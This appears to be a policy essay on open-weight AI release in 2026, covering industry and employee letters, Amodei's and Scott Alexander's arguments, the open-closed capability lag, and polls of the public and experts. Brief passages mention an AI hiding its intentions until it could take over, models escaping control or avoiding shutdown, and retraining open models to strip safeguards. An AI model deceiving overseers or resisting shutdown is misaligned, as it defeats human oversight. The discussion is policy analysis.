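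Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta, Mozilla and Hugging Face were among the first to sign the industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), and OpenAI signed later. The signatories admit that nobody can control weights after release, or easily trace modified versions. But they argue that closed models can also fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". The shutdown of Fable 5 in June was a recent example. No official could have shut down a hospital's or bank's own copy of a model in the same way.

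Many signatories would gain from open weights. NVIDIA sells the chips that run the models, and cloud companies rent out the machines. Their argument about dependence is still a good one, but their argument about safety relies on the comparison with open-source software that Seger and colleagues criticised in 2023.

That week, Mark Zuckerberg argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that the benefits of distributing AI widely outweigh the risks "by quite a margin", according to Nolan, and that superintelligence should not belong to a few institutions. He opposed a ban on Chinese models and wanted the United States to build better ones. In 2025, by contrast, he had promised to be careful about what Meta open-sourced.

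Another argument for open models concerns political freedom rather than income. A government that can make a company switch off a hosted model can also press it to change what the model tells people. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares people who have their own models to free yeomen and those who depend on a company's service to serfs. An open model can also be censored by its maker, but users can remove the censorship with a little retraining, as Howard's example of Qwen 2 showed. Criminals can use the same technique to remove safeguards, and a developer can't prevent this while still letting citizens remove censorship.

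Amodei replied to the industry in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July. He denied that the company had ever wanted a ban on open weights, and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States. He thought it hardly mattered whether that government published the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for its army. He therefore wanted to keep advanced chips out of China and stop industrial-scale distillation. To guard against misuse and models that escape control, he wanted mandatory tests before release for both open and closed models.

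This position is more consistent than his critics acknowledged, because it would allow a safe open model and block an unsafe closed one. However, the hardest decision would depend on tests that may be inconclusive, as they were for Claude Opus 4. Alexander noticed a related ambiguity. If Amodei supports only open models without dangerous abilities, and the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, mandatory testing may block the best open models without anyone calling it a ban. Anthropic would then face less competition, although Amodei denies that this is the aim.

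The employees who signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* believed that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, as thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. About 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of its release, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. The signatures show unusual concern among senior people, but they don't show what most staff thought.

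Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the letter understated the danger. He argued that engineers who disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse would close it at once. The softer wording probably attracted more signatures, and it let people sign without agreeing on when a slowdown would be needed.

OpenAI took both sides of the division, signing the industry letter and endorsing the employees' one. The letters are compatible in principle, because a country could slow its most advanced research and still let developers publish weaker models, but they conflict if developers abroad keep working. Closed companies that paused alone would lose their lead over open models, and so lose time to prepare for what those models will be able to do. President Trump had the same worry about controls in general. He told reporters that his administration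 was considering controls but did not want to "come in second to China", which he thought had virtually none.

### Alexander's case for waiting

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander expects open weights to become too dangerous eventually but opposes a campaign to restrict them now. He argues that governments rarely act to prevent a disaster and often overreact after one, so people who want precautions should save their political effort for dangers where responding after the first disaster would be too late. One such danger is a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which he expects would hide its intentions until it could win.

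He thinks criminal hacking is different. Open models might cause billions of dollars of damage, but governments would act long before the internet collapsed. He applies the same reasoning to biological terrorism, with less confidence. Most such attacks have killed nobody. AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and an AI-assisted attack that killed two people would be enough to get open weights banned. If no disaster came, society would keep a valuable freedom that an early ban would have destroyed.

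Alexander himself raises the strongest objection, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the small increase and the enormous one. If that interval lasts a year and people attempt attacks at random, twice a year on average, the chance of no warning is about 14%. If they average one attempt every two years, it is about 61%. He expects better AI to make attempts more common, which would make a warning more likely.

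Waiting for a small disaster before a government bans new releases is riskier than it looks, because published models cannot be recalled. The model that helped the attacker would stay on thousands of computers after the ban, along with any stronger ones that developers had already published. Better tools might also make the same models more capable later, as they did with GPT-4. Waiting is safe only if the models already public when the disaster happens cannot do something much worse. That is fairly likely for hacking, where each attack reveals flaws that people can repair, but much less certain for biology.

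### Software flaws and pandemics

Supporters and opponents of open weights disagree most about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. An episode in October 2026 shows how software can favour defenders. Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

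News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would strike before websites had installed the fixes. Some organisations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026).

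Defenders did well here because they found the flaws first and one repair worked for everyone. Five days without a reported disaster is limited evidence, since an attacker can break in quietly and wait. The case also supports open weights less than it may seem to, because the researchers used hosted models. It supports giving defenders good tools, which vetted access can also do. Hugging Face's experience is better evidence for open weights, because the defenders had the data, skill and accounts and still could not get a hosted model to help.

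That problem may become more common. A company that hosts a model has to make it refuse anything that resembles an attack, and this also affects honest users without special approval. Criminals can avoid these refusals by using an open model. For a hospital outside the vetted programmes, the most useful model for studying an attack may therefore be an open one, even when a stronger hosted model exists. Widening vetted access or approving defenders before an emergency would reduce this disadvantage. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

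Defenders cannot protect people from a new virus as quickly as they can update software. Amodei fears that capable models could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years even in a best case like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for developing COVID-19 vaccines. A laboratory with an open model could design a vaccine faster, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of others. The need for laboratory skill may stop most attackers, as the Active Site trial suggested. If it no longer does, wide access will favour attackers much more than it does in software.

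The industry letter does not distinguish between these cases. Its claim that open models strengthen defence is plausible for software, where many teams can find and repair flaws, but has little support for biology. A policy could reasonably be more permissive about one ability than the other.

### Whether the open-weight lag is long enough

The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. Alexander puts the lag at about six months and thinks it has been stable for several years. Amodei believes distillation lets Chinese developers get within a few months of the leading American models. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon match the abilities its agents used in July.

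This lag is what Toner calls the adaptation buffer. If it held for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, open models would have reached the same level between early August and early November. They would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. These projections are rough because a model can catch up in general ability and still be worse at hacking.

| What defenders must do | Time needed | Does it fit into four to seven months? |
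|---|---|---|
| Patch a serious flaw in open-source software | Two weeks on average, in Project Glasswing's early results | Yes, for one flaw |
| Repair a known flaw across an industry | 63 days on average | Yes, if work starts promptly |
| Use the best head start in Landolt and colleagues' game | 168 days, or about five and a half months | Only if the lag is near the longer end |
| Produce a defence against a new pandemic virus | Years | No |

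Whether the lag is long enough to fix software flaws depends on how many there are. It is long enough for Mozilla, which can assign a hundred people to the work, but perhaps not for a volunteer with a long list of flaws to fix.

A lag of four to seven months also leaves open models further behind than it once did, because models now improve faster. If hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, as the institute estimated in February, the best open models would have between about a third and just over half of the ability of the best closed ones. An attacker using a model with half the ability of the best one can still do great harm to someone with poor defences.

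The lag will shrink if American companies slow down and others do not. But if Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, a pause in new American models would slow them too, because they would have less to learn from. Nobody has measured this effect well enough to say how much a pause would reduce the American lead.

### Whom a national restriction would reach

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The Record explains in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to bar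 the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

A restriction of this kind could reduce a real danger. A model may have hidden faults or biases that its maker could exploit, and an electricity company that builds its systems around such a model will find it hard to replace. This is Collingridge's dilemma again. The best argument for the chairs' proposal is that it would take effect while change is still fairly easy, and only where a failure would be most serious.

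The chairs' proposal would do almost nothing to stop criminals. Amodei had made this point in July about a wider ban, which would restrict legitimate American businesses even though they are unlikely to be the ones misusing a model. Attackers abroad could still download it, and a rule about software would not deter an attacker in the United States who is willing to break into a bank. A wide ban would also have deprived Hugging Face of the model it used against its attackers, although the chairs' narrower proposal might not have.

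Only restricting an open model before publication could keep it from people who would misuse it, and it is now mostly companies in China that decide whether to restrict the strongest ones. Amodei acknowledges that mandatory testing would have to be global and would need the Chinese government's agreement. He thinks a limited agreement on biological weapons is possible, because a pandemic would threaten China as well.

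China's policy is unsettled. Its companies continue to publish strong models, but Moonshot's decision in October to remove hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data shows that at least one of them now sees preventing misuse as its responsibility. The Chinese and American governments still disagree strongly about distillation. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). One American official called it the main reason the gap between the two countries' models had narrowed.

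If China restricted open releases, American companies that had built products on Chinese models would keep the copies they had but get no new versions, whatever Congress decided. If China kept allowing them, American tests could make American models safer while attackers used other models. The chairs' call for good American open models would help the companies in the first case, but it would not stop attackers in the second, because they can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards.

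## What surveys show about changes in public and expert opinion

Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman publicly changed their minds about release, but surveys are a better guide to what other people think. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026, up six points from its December 2025 poll. YouGov (2026) had reported a higher figure, 75%, at the start of April 2026, but a difference between two organizations' polls does not necessarily mean that opinion changed.

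### Questions that pollsters have repeated

The best evidence of change comes from polls that repeat a question in the same way over time. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) covers six years of answers about whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The latest answers came from 3,488 adults surveyed from 22 to 28 June 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a telephone poll of 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March 2026, which repeated questions from April 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) tracks whether people think AI does more harm than good.

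The National AI Opinion Monitor, led by researchers at Rutgers University, ran three survey waves between October 2024 and August 2026. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* compares 4,767 people surveyed in late 2024 with 5,154 surveyed between 5 July and 1 August 2026. Respondents had volunteered for online surveys, and the researchers weighted their answers to match the population. Pew, by contrast, recruits its panel at random.

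YouGov has asked several times how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race. It surveyed 20,810 adults in April 2023 and 1,989 that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs reports the answers of 1,110 adults in late 2024.

| Answer | Share of Americans over time |
|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (June 2026) |
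| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac University) | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) |
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac University) | 69% (April 2025), 74% (March 2026) |
| Confident that AI will act in the public interest (Rutgers) | About 46% in both late 2024 and July 2026 |
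| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (late 2024) |
| AI should be one of Washington's top five priorities (Navigator Research) | 7% (December 2025), 11% (August 2026), 16% (September), 21% (October) |

These series show no steady rise in fear. Pew's measure of concern jumped between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT became popular, and has hardly moved since. Gallup's fell after 2023 but was back at its 2023 level in 2026, so someone who saw only its last two results would think Americans had turned against AI. Fear of extinction fell by ten points in YouGov's polls while Pew's figure stayed level, so people can worry less about one danger and just as much about AI in general.

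Quinnipiac's 11-point rise in expected harm is too large to be explained by sampling error. The latest poll has a margin of error of 3.3 points, and if the earlier one was similar, the difference between them has a margin of about 4.7. The five-point rise on regulation only just exceeds that. Some of the new pessimists may have had no opinion before, since the share who gave no answer about harm fell from 18% to 11%. The share who thought that the people leading AI development did not represent their interests also rose, from 37% to 47% (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

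Opposite changes in opinion can also cancel out in an average. In the Rutgers surveys, Democrats' confidence in AI fell from 56% to 44% while Republicans' rose from 45% to 56%. Republicans took over the White House between the two surveys and promoted AI, which might explain these shifts, but the surveys did not test this. The share of Americans who said AI made them angry rose from 19% to 30%.

The clearest recent change is among young adults. In Pew's surveys, the share of people under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 47% in 2025 to 55% in 2026. Over the same year, Gallup found that the share of young adults who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%. These results are more believable together because the two organisations found a similar change by asking different questions of different people. Both also found young adults more worried about jobs, so this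 is weak evidence about their views on releasing powerful AI.

### Before and after the events of 2026

Americans were already cautious when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The YouGov survey in which 75% wanted more regulation had ended five days earlier, and 46% of its respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on society. Quinnipiac had also recorded its increases by then. Pew conducted its June survey while Fable 5 was offline on the government's orders, and got the same result as in 2023.

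Polls on the speed of AI development seem to show the same stability. In February 2026, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In late September, after the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's pause, the figure was 64% in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). But 16% of Pew's respondents answered "not sure", while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose a speed. Among respondents who gave an opinion, the share who thought AI was moving too fast was 75% in February and 66% in September. The two polls therefore cannot establish whether opinion moved by a few points, but neither way of counting suggests a large increase in alarm.

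In a third poll, conducted by the Economist and YouGov in May, 71% of Americans said AI is moving too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The share could have risen by eight points in three months and then fallen back, but a difference in the pollsters' methods is a more likely explanation.

AI became more important to people as a political issue in 2026. The share who wanted the president and Congress to treat it as one of their top five priorities tripled in ten months, with most of the growth coming after August. By then, AI ranked level with crime and taxes but far behind the cost of living, which stood at 61%. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that, in a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken just before this growth, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named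 it as one of their two most important issues.

The timing suggests that the summer's events made AI a more important issue, but the polls do not establish this. People were also reading about lost jobs and new data centres, and an election was approaching. To measure the effect of the Hugging Face incident, a pollster would have needed to question the same people shortly before and after it, and find out which had heard of it. Simply comparing those who had heard of it with those who had not would not be enough, because people who follow technology news differ from others in other ways.

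### What people say about release

Several polls have asked directly about conditions for releasing a model. *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) reports a poll commissioned in September 2025 by Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which advocates stronger regulation of AI, reports a survey of likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, the two days between the release of Fable 5 and the government's order against it. Verasight, a commercial polling company, surveyed people a week after the order for its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026).

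| Proposal | Sample | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must prove that systems are safe before release (Demand Progress) | 2,000 adults | 76% | 12% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release (AI Policy Institute) | 1,007 likely voters | 71% | 13% |
| Required review instead of voluntary review (AI Policy Institute) | 1,007 likely voters | 65% | 22% |
| Independent review before the most powerful systems are deployed (Verasight) | 1,690 adults | 89% | 12% |
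| Federal power to block a system "found to pose a risk" (Verasight) | 1,690 adults | 81% | 19% |

Verasight's figures are probably the highest partly because it did not offer "unsure" as an answer to these questions. But the majorities are large in every poll, and Democrats and Republicans mostly agree. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans would let the government block a risky release.

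The survey questions leave out the hardest part of the decision, which is not knowing whether a model is dangerous. Nobody can prove that a language model is safe, and people who want proof may be imagining something like a crash test for a car. Few people would object to blocking a system that officials have already found to be risky. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it could not tell whether the model was dangerous, and a pollster would have to describe that uncertainty to learn how much of it people will accept.

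None of these questions mentions open weights or asks whether Anthropic was right to withhold Mythos Preview. Someone who supports testing before release might want to ban downloads of a powerful model, or might only want the developer to test it before publishing it. The results therefore give politicians a reason to require tests but little guidance on which form of release to allow afterwards.

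Verasight came closest to asking about a real decision when it asked whom people trusted more to judge whether the disputed Anthropic model was safe. Thirty percent chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion. Only 51% of the sample had heard of Claude. When Verasight asked about such disputes in general, 49% wanted the government to have the final say, 15% preferred the companies, and 35% were unsure. Forty-three percent thought the companies' proposals for regulation were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

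People also tend to overestimate what they know about AI. In the latest Rutgers survey, 59% of respondents said they understood the basics of how it works. Respondents then judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and scored 48% on average, about what guessing would produce. Daily users were much more confident but scored only 49%. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, found in February that 56% of adults had heard little or nothing about a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, which the industry had followed closely.

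The public can reasonably demand caution about AI without understanding it, just as passengers can want aircraft inspections without understanding engines. But given the public's lack of knowledge, a poll asking people to choose between vetted access and staged release would mostly measure how the pollster explained the two options.

### The effect of wording, samples and sponsors

The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways and found support ranging from 59% to 78%. The same people answered over the same two days, so the 19-point difference comes from the questions. Support was lowest for federal national-security testing of the most capable models and highest when the only alternative was no regulation. In that question, one option would require companies to stop AI from helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control, while the other had no regulation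 and left users with all responsibility for illegal acts. Many people who dislike regulation would hesitate to choose the second option.

The institute published its wording and tested its own results. It also showed how much answers depend on the alternative offered: 57% wanted to ban a local data centre when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, but only 38% did when the alternative came with safeguards.

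A smaller change in wording can matter too. Verasight told half its sample that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund, and told the other half only that "a Senator" had. Support was 64% with the name and 69% without it, a difference about as large as chance could produce. Among Republicans, support was 48% with the name and 59% without it.

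The number of possible answers also affects results. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 65% of adults in February and March 2026 thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. At almost the same time, Quinnipiac found that 74% thought it was not doing enough. Annenberg also offered "about the right amount", which 26% chose, while Quinnipiac asked a yes-or-no question.

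Online samples differ in how much their respondents use AI, which can affect results because frequent users are more hopeful about it. About 37% of YouGov's sample in April 2026 used AI at least weekly, compared with 56% of Verasight's in June. Navigator Research found that 26% of frequent users were more anxious than hopeful, compared with 58% of people who seldom or never used AI. If those were the only two groups, a sample with 37% frequent users would be 46% anxious, and one with 56% would be 40% anxious. The results would differ by six points even if no one's views had changed.

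Some of the polls with the strongest results come from groups that want more regulation, so their results call for some caution. But Annenberg, Quinnipiac and Rutgers also found majorities for stricter government action. Anthropic, which has its own interest in the answers, found broad agreement that AI companies should be accountable. Its survey covered 51,993 people in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. A sample that large nearly eliminates random sampling error, but it doesn't correct for bias from how questions are worded.

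### What people would give up

Support for a precaution means more if people know what they would lose. Demand Progress asked whether people preferred more oversight, even if AI progressed more slowly, or faster progress with less oversight. More oversight was preferred by 54% and faster progress by 23%. When a question mentioned no sacrifice, 76% wanted proof of safety. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers proved that advanced AI was safe. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

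Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance, asked 2,036 people about trade-offs in AI policy. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* reports that support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% if the United States would have to cede control. This is a problem for mandatory testing, which Dario Amodei thinks would have to be global and would need China's agreement. Many voters who support tests at home may oppose the international agreement needed to make them effective against foreign open models.

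RAND surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) report in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* that 78% rated oversight of the most capable systems at six or more out of ten, and 72% gave American leadership in AI a similar rating. When people chose whom they would trust to manage such systems, partnerships between countries or between government and business were more popular than the US government alone. The most common single answer was "none of the above", which Sargent and colleagues interpret as having no opinion, though some people may have meant that they trusted nobody on the list.

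Navigator's poll also shows distrust of both officials and companies. People could pick up to three bodies they trusted to regulate AI, and 48% picked independent experts from outside government and the industry, while only 21% picked AI companies. Such experts have little part in the government review that began in 2026, since officials run the tests and do not publish the results.

### Surveys of researchers and governance specialists

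Surveys of experts are smaller and rarer than surveys of the public. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey took place in the autumn of 2019, while OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages. About 59% agreed that institutions should review work for possible harms before publication. Most thought that researchers should always share a description of their methods, but far fewer thought they should always share the trained model. Many researchers therefore accepted the idea behind OpenAI's experiment, even though some of their colleagues criticised it loudly. Only 17% of those invited took part, and people who care about ethics may have been more likely to reply.

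In a 2016 survey led by Katja Grace, 49% of machine-learning researchers thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority. When researchers were asked again, the share was 68% in a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, then 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023 in Grace's later surveys. Most of the increase came before GPT-3 existed, and the share barely changed after ChatGPT's release. The question is about research funding and attention, so a researcher could want more of both and still favour open weights.

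In the spring of 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society what companies building very capable AI should do. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023) reports the 51 replies. On average, respondents agreed with each of the 50 proposals, which included deploying powerful models in stages and not publishing a powerful model's weights unless the developer could show that the model was safe enough. About 98% of respondents wanted tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment.

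The near-unanimity partly reflects who answered. Schuett and colleagues invited people who already worked on the governance of advanced AI, and few of the academics and start-up founders who opposed SB 1047 would have been among them. Respondents could also easily agree that companies "should" do something because they didn't have to say what the companies would sacrifice. Anthropic later weakened some of its promises because its competitors had not made similar ones. Both studies surveyed people only once, so neither can show whether its respondents have since changed their minds about release.

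Surveys also cannot separate an expert's judgement from the influence of an employer. In Schuett's survey, people at AI companies agreed with the proposals somewhat more than academics did. They may have known more about the dangers, or they may have approved of rules that their employers already followed. An academic who needs downloadable models for research has a reason to oppose limits on releasing them. Anonymity lets people answer without fear of their managers, but it does not remove selection effects, because people who think a company is reckless are less likely to join it and more likely to leave. Anthropic's employees were more likely than OpenAI's to sign the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development, which could be due to differences in beliefs, hiring or views about what the company would welcome.

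### A forecast of biological risk

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, to estimate probabilities. The main question was how likely a human-caused epidemic was to kill more than 100,000 people. The institute reported their answers in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025).

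The median specialist put the chance at 0.3% a year. When the institute asked what the chance would be if a language model could match a top team of virologists on SecureBio's test of practical laboratory problems, the median rose to 1.5%. Over ten years, those annual risks add up to about 3% and 14%.

Most of the specialists expected models to reach that level only after 2030. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, about two months after the survey ended. Tests by SecureBio and the institute found that o3 already performed as well as a top team, so by the specialists' reasoning, the higher estimate now applied.

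The specialists also estimated the risk if developers kept the most capable models closed and protected them against jailbreaks, and companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen their orders and customers. Their median estimate fell to 0.4% a year, or about 4% over ten years, so they expected these precautions to remove more than nine-tenths of the added risk. Because the estimate covers all the precautions together, it does not show what limits on open weights would achieve alone.

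The world did not adopt that package. By August 2025, about four months after o3's release, a retrained copy of the open-weight gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 in biology, so the part of the package that depended on keeping such models closed had largely failed.

Specialists who were wrong by five years or more about the timing of the technology may also have been wrong about its effect on the risk, which they estimated at 1.5%. They treated success on a difficult test as a sign that a model would help people in the laboratory. The Active Site trial is a reason to lower their estimate, at least for novices. People who believe that epidemics are a serious danger are more likely to become biosecurity specialists, which could have raised both the 0.3% and the 1.5%. The fivefold increase is probably more informative than either number, because a general tendency to exaggerate would affect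 both.

Forecasts of this kind are also almost impossible to check, because under all three estimates the expected result is that no such epidemic happens in the next ten years.

### Whether experts come to agree

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested whether long discussion brings experts closer together, as it should if they disagree only because they have read different things. In a 2022 tournament, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters spent months exchanging arguments about threats to humanity, with prizes for good forecasts and persuasive reasoning. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

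The institute then chose 22 people for a closer study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Eleven were very concerned about AI and eleven were sceptical. For eight weeks in 2023 they read each other's material, talked to experts and tried to find the questions that divided them. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or an irrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100.

| Group | Median before | Median after |
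|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The concerned group's estimate was 250 times as high as the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times as high at the end. By then each side could describe the other's position well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of the gap. The groups also expected broadly similar things in the next few years. They looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and would change their minds. The most useful was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down, but even the answer to that would have closed only a small part of the gap.

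Much of the disagreement was about timing and how quickly the world changes. The sceptics thought there was a 30% chance that AI would lead to a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, not far below the concerned group's 40%. The sceptics tended to reason from how slowly societies have usually changed, while the concerned group thought that a more intelligent system would make past experience a poor guide.

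The institute selected these small groups because they disagreed, and they met before the models of 2025 and 2026 existed. Still, the results suggest that better tests alone will not settle the argument over release. Two experts can accept the same measurement of a model's abilities and still disagree about publishing its weights, because their answers, like Greenblatt's, depend on what they expect later models to do.
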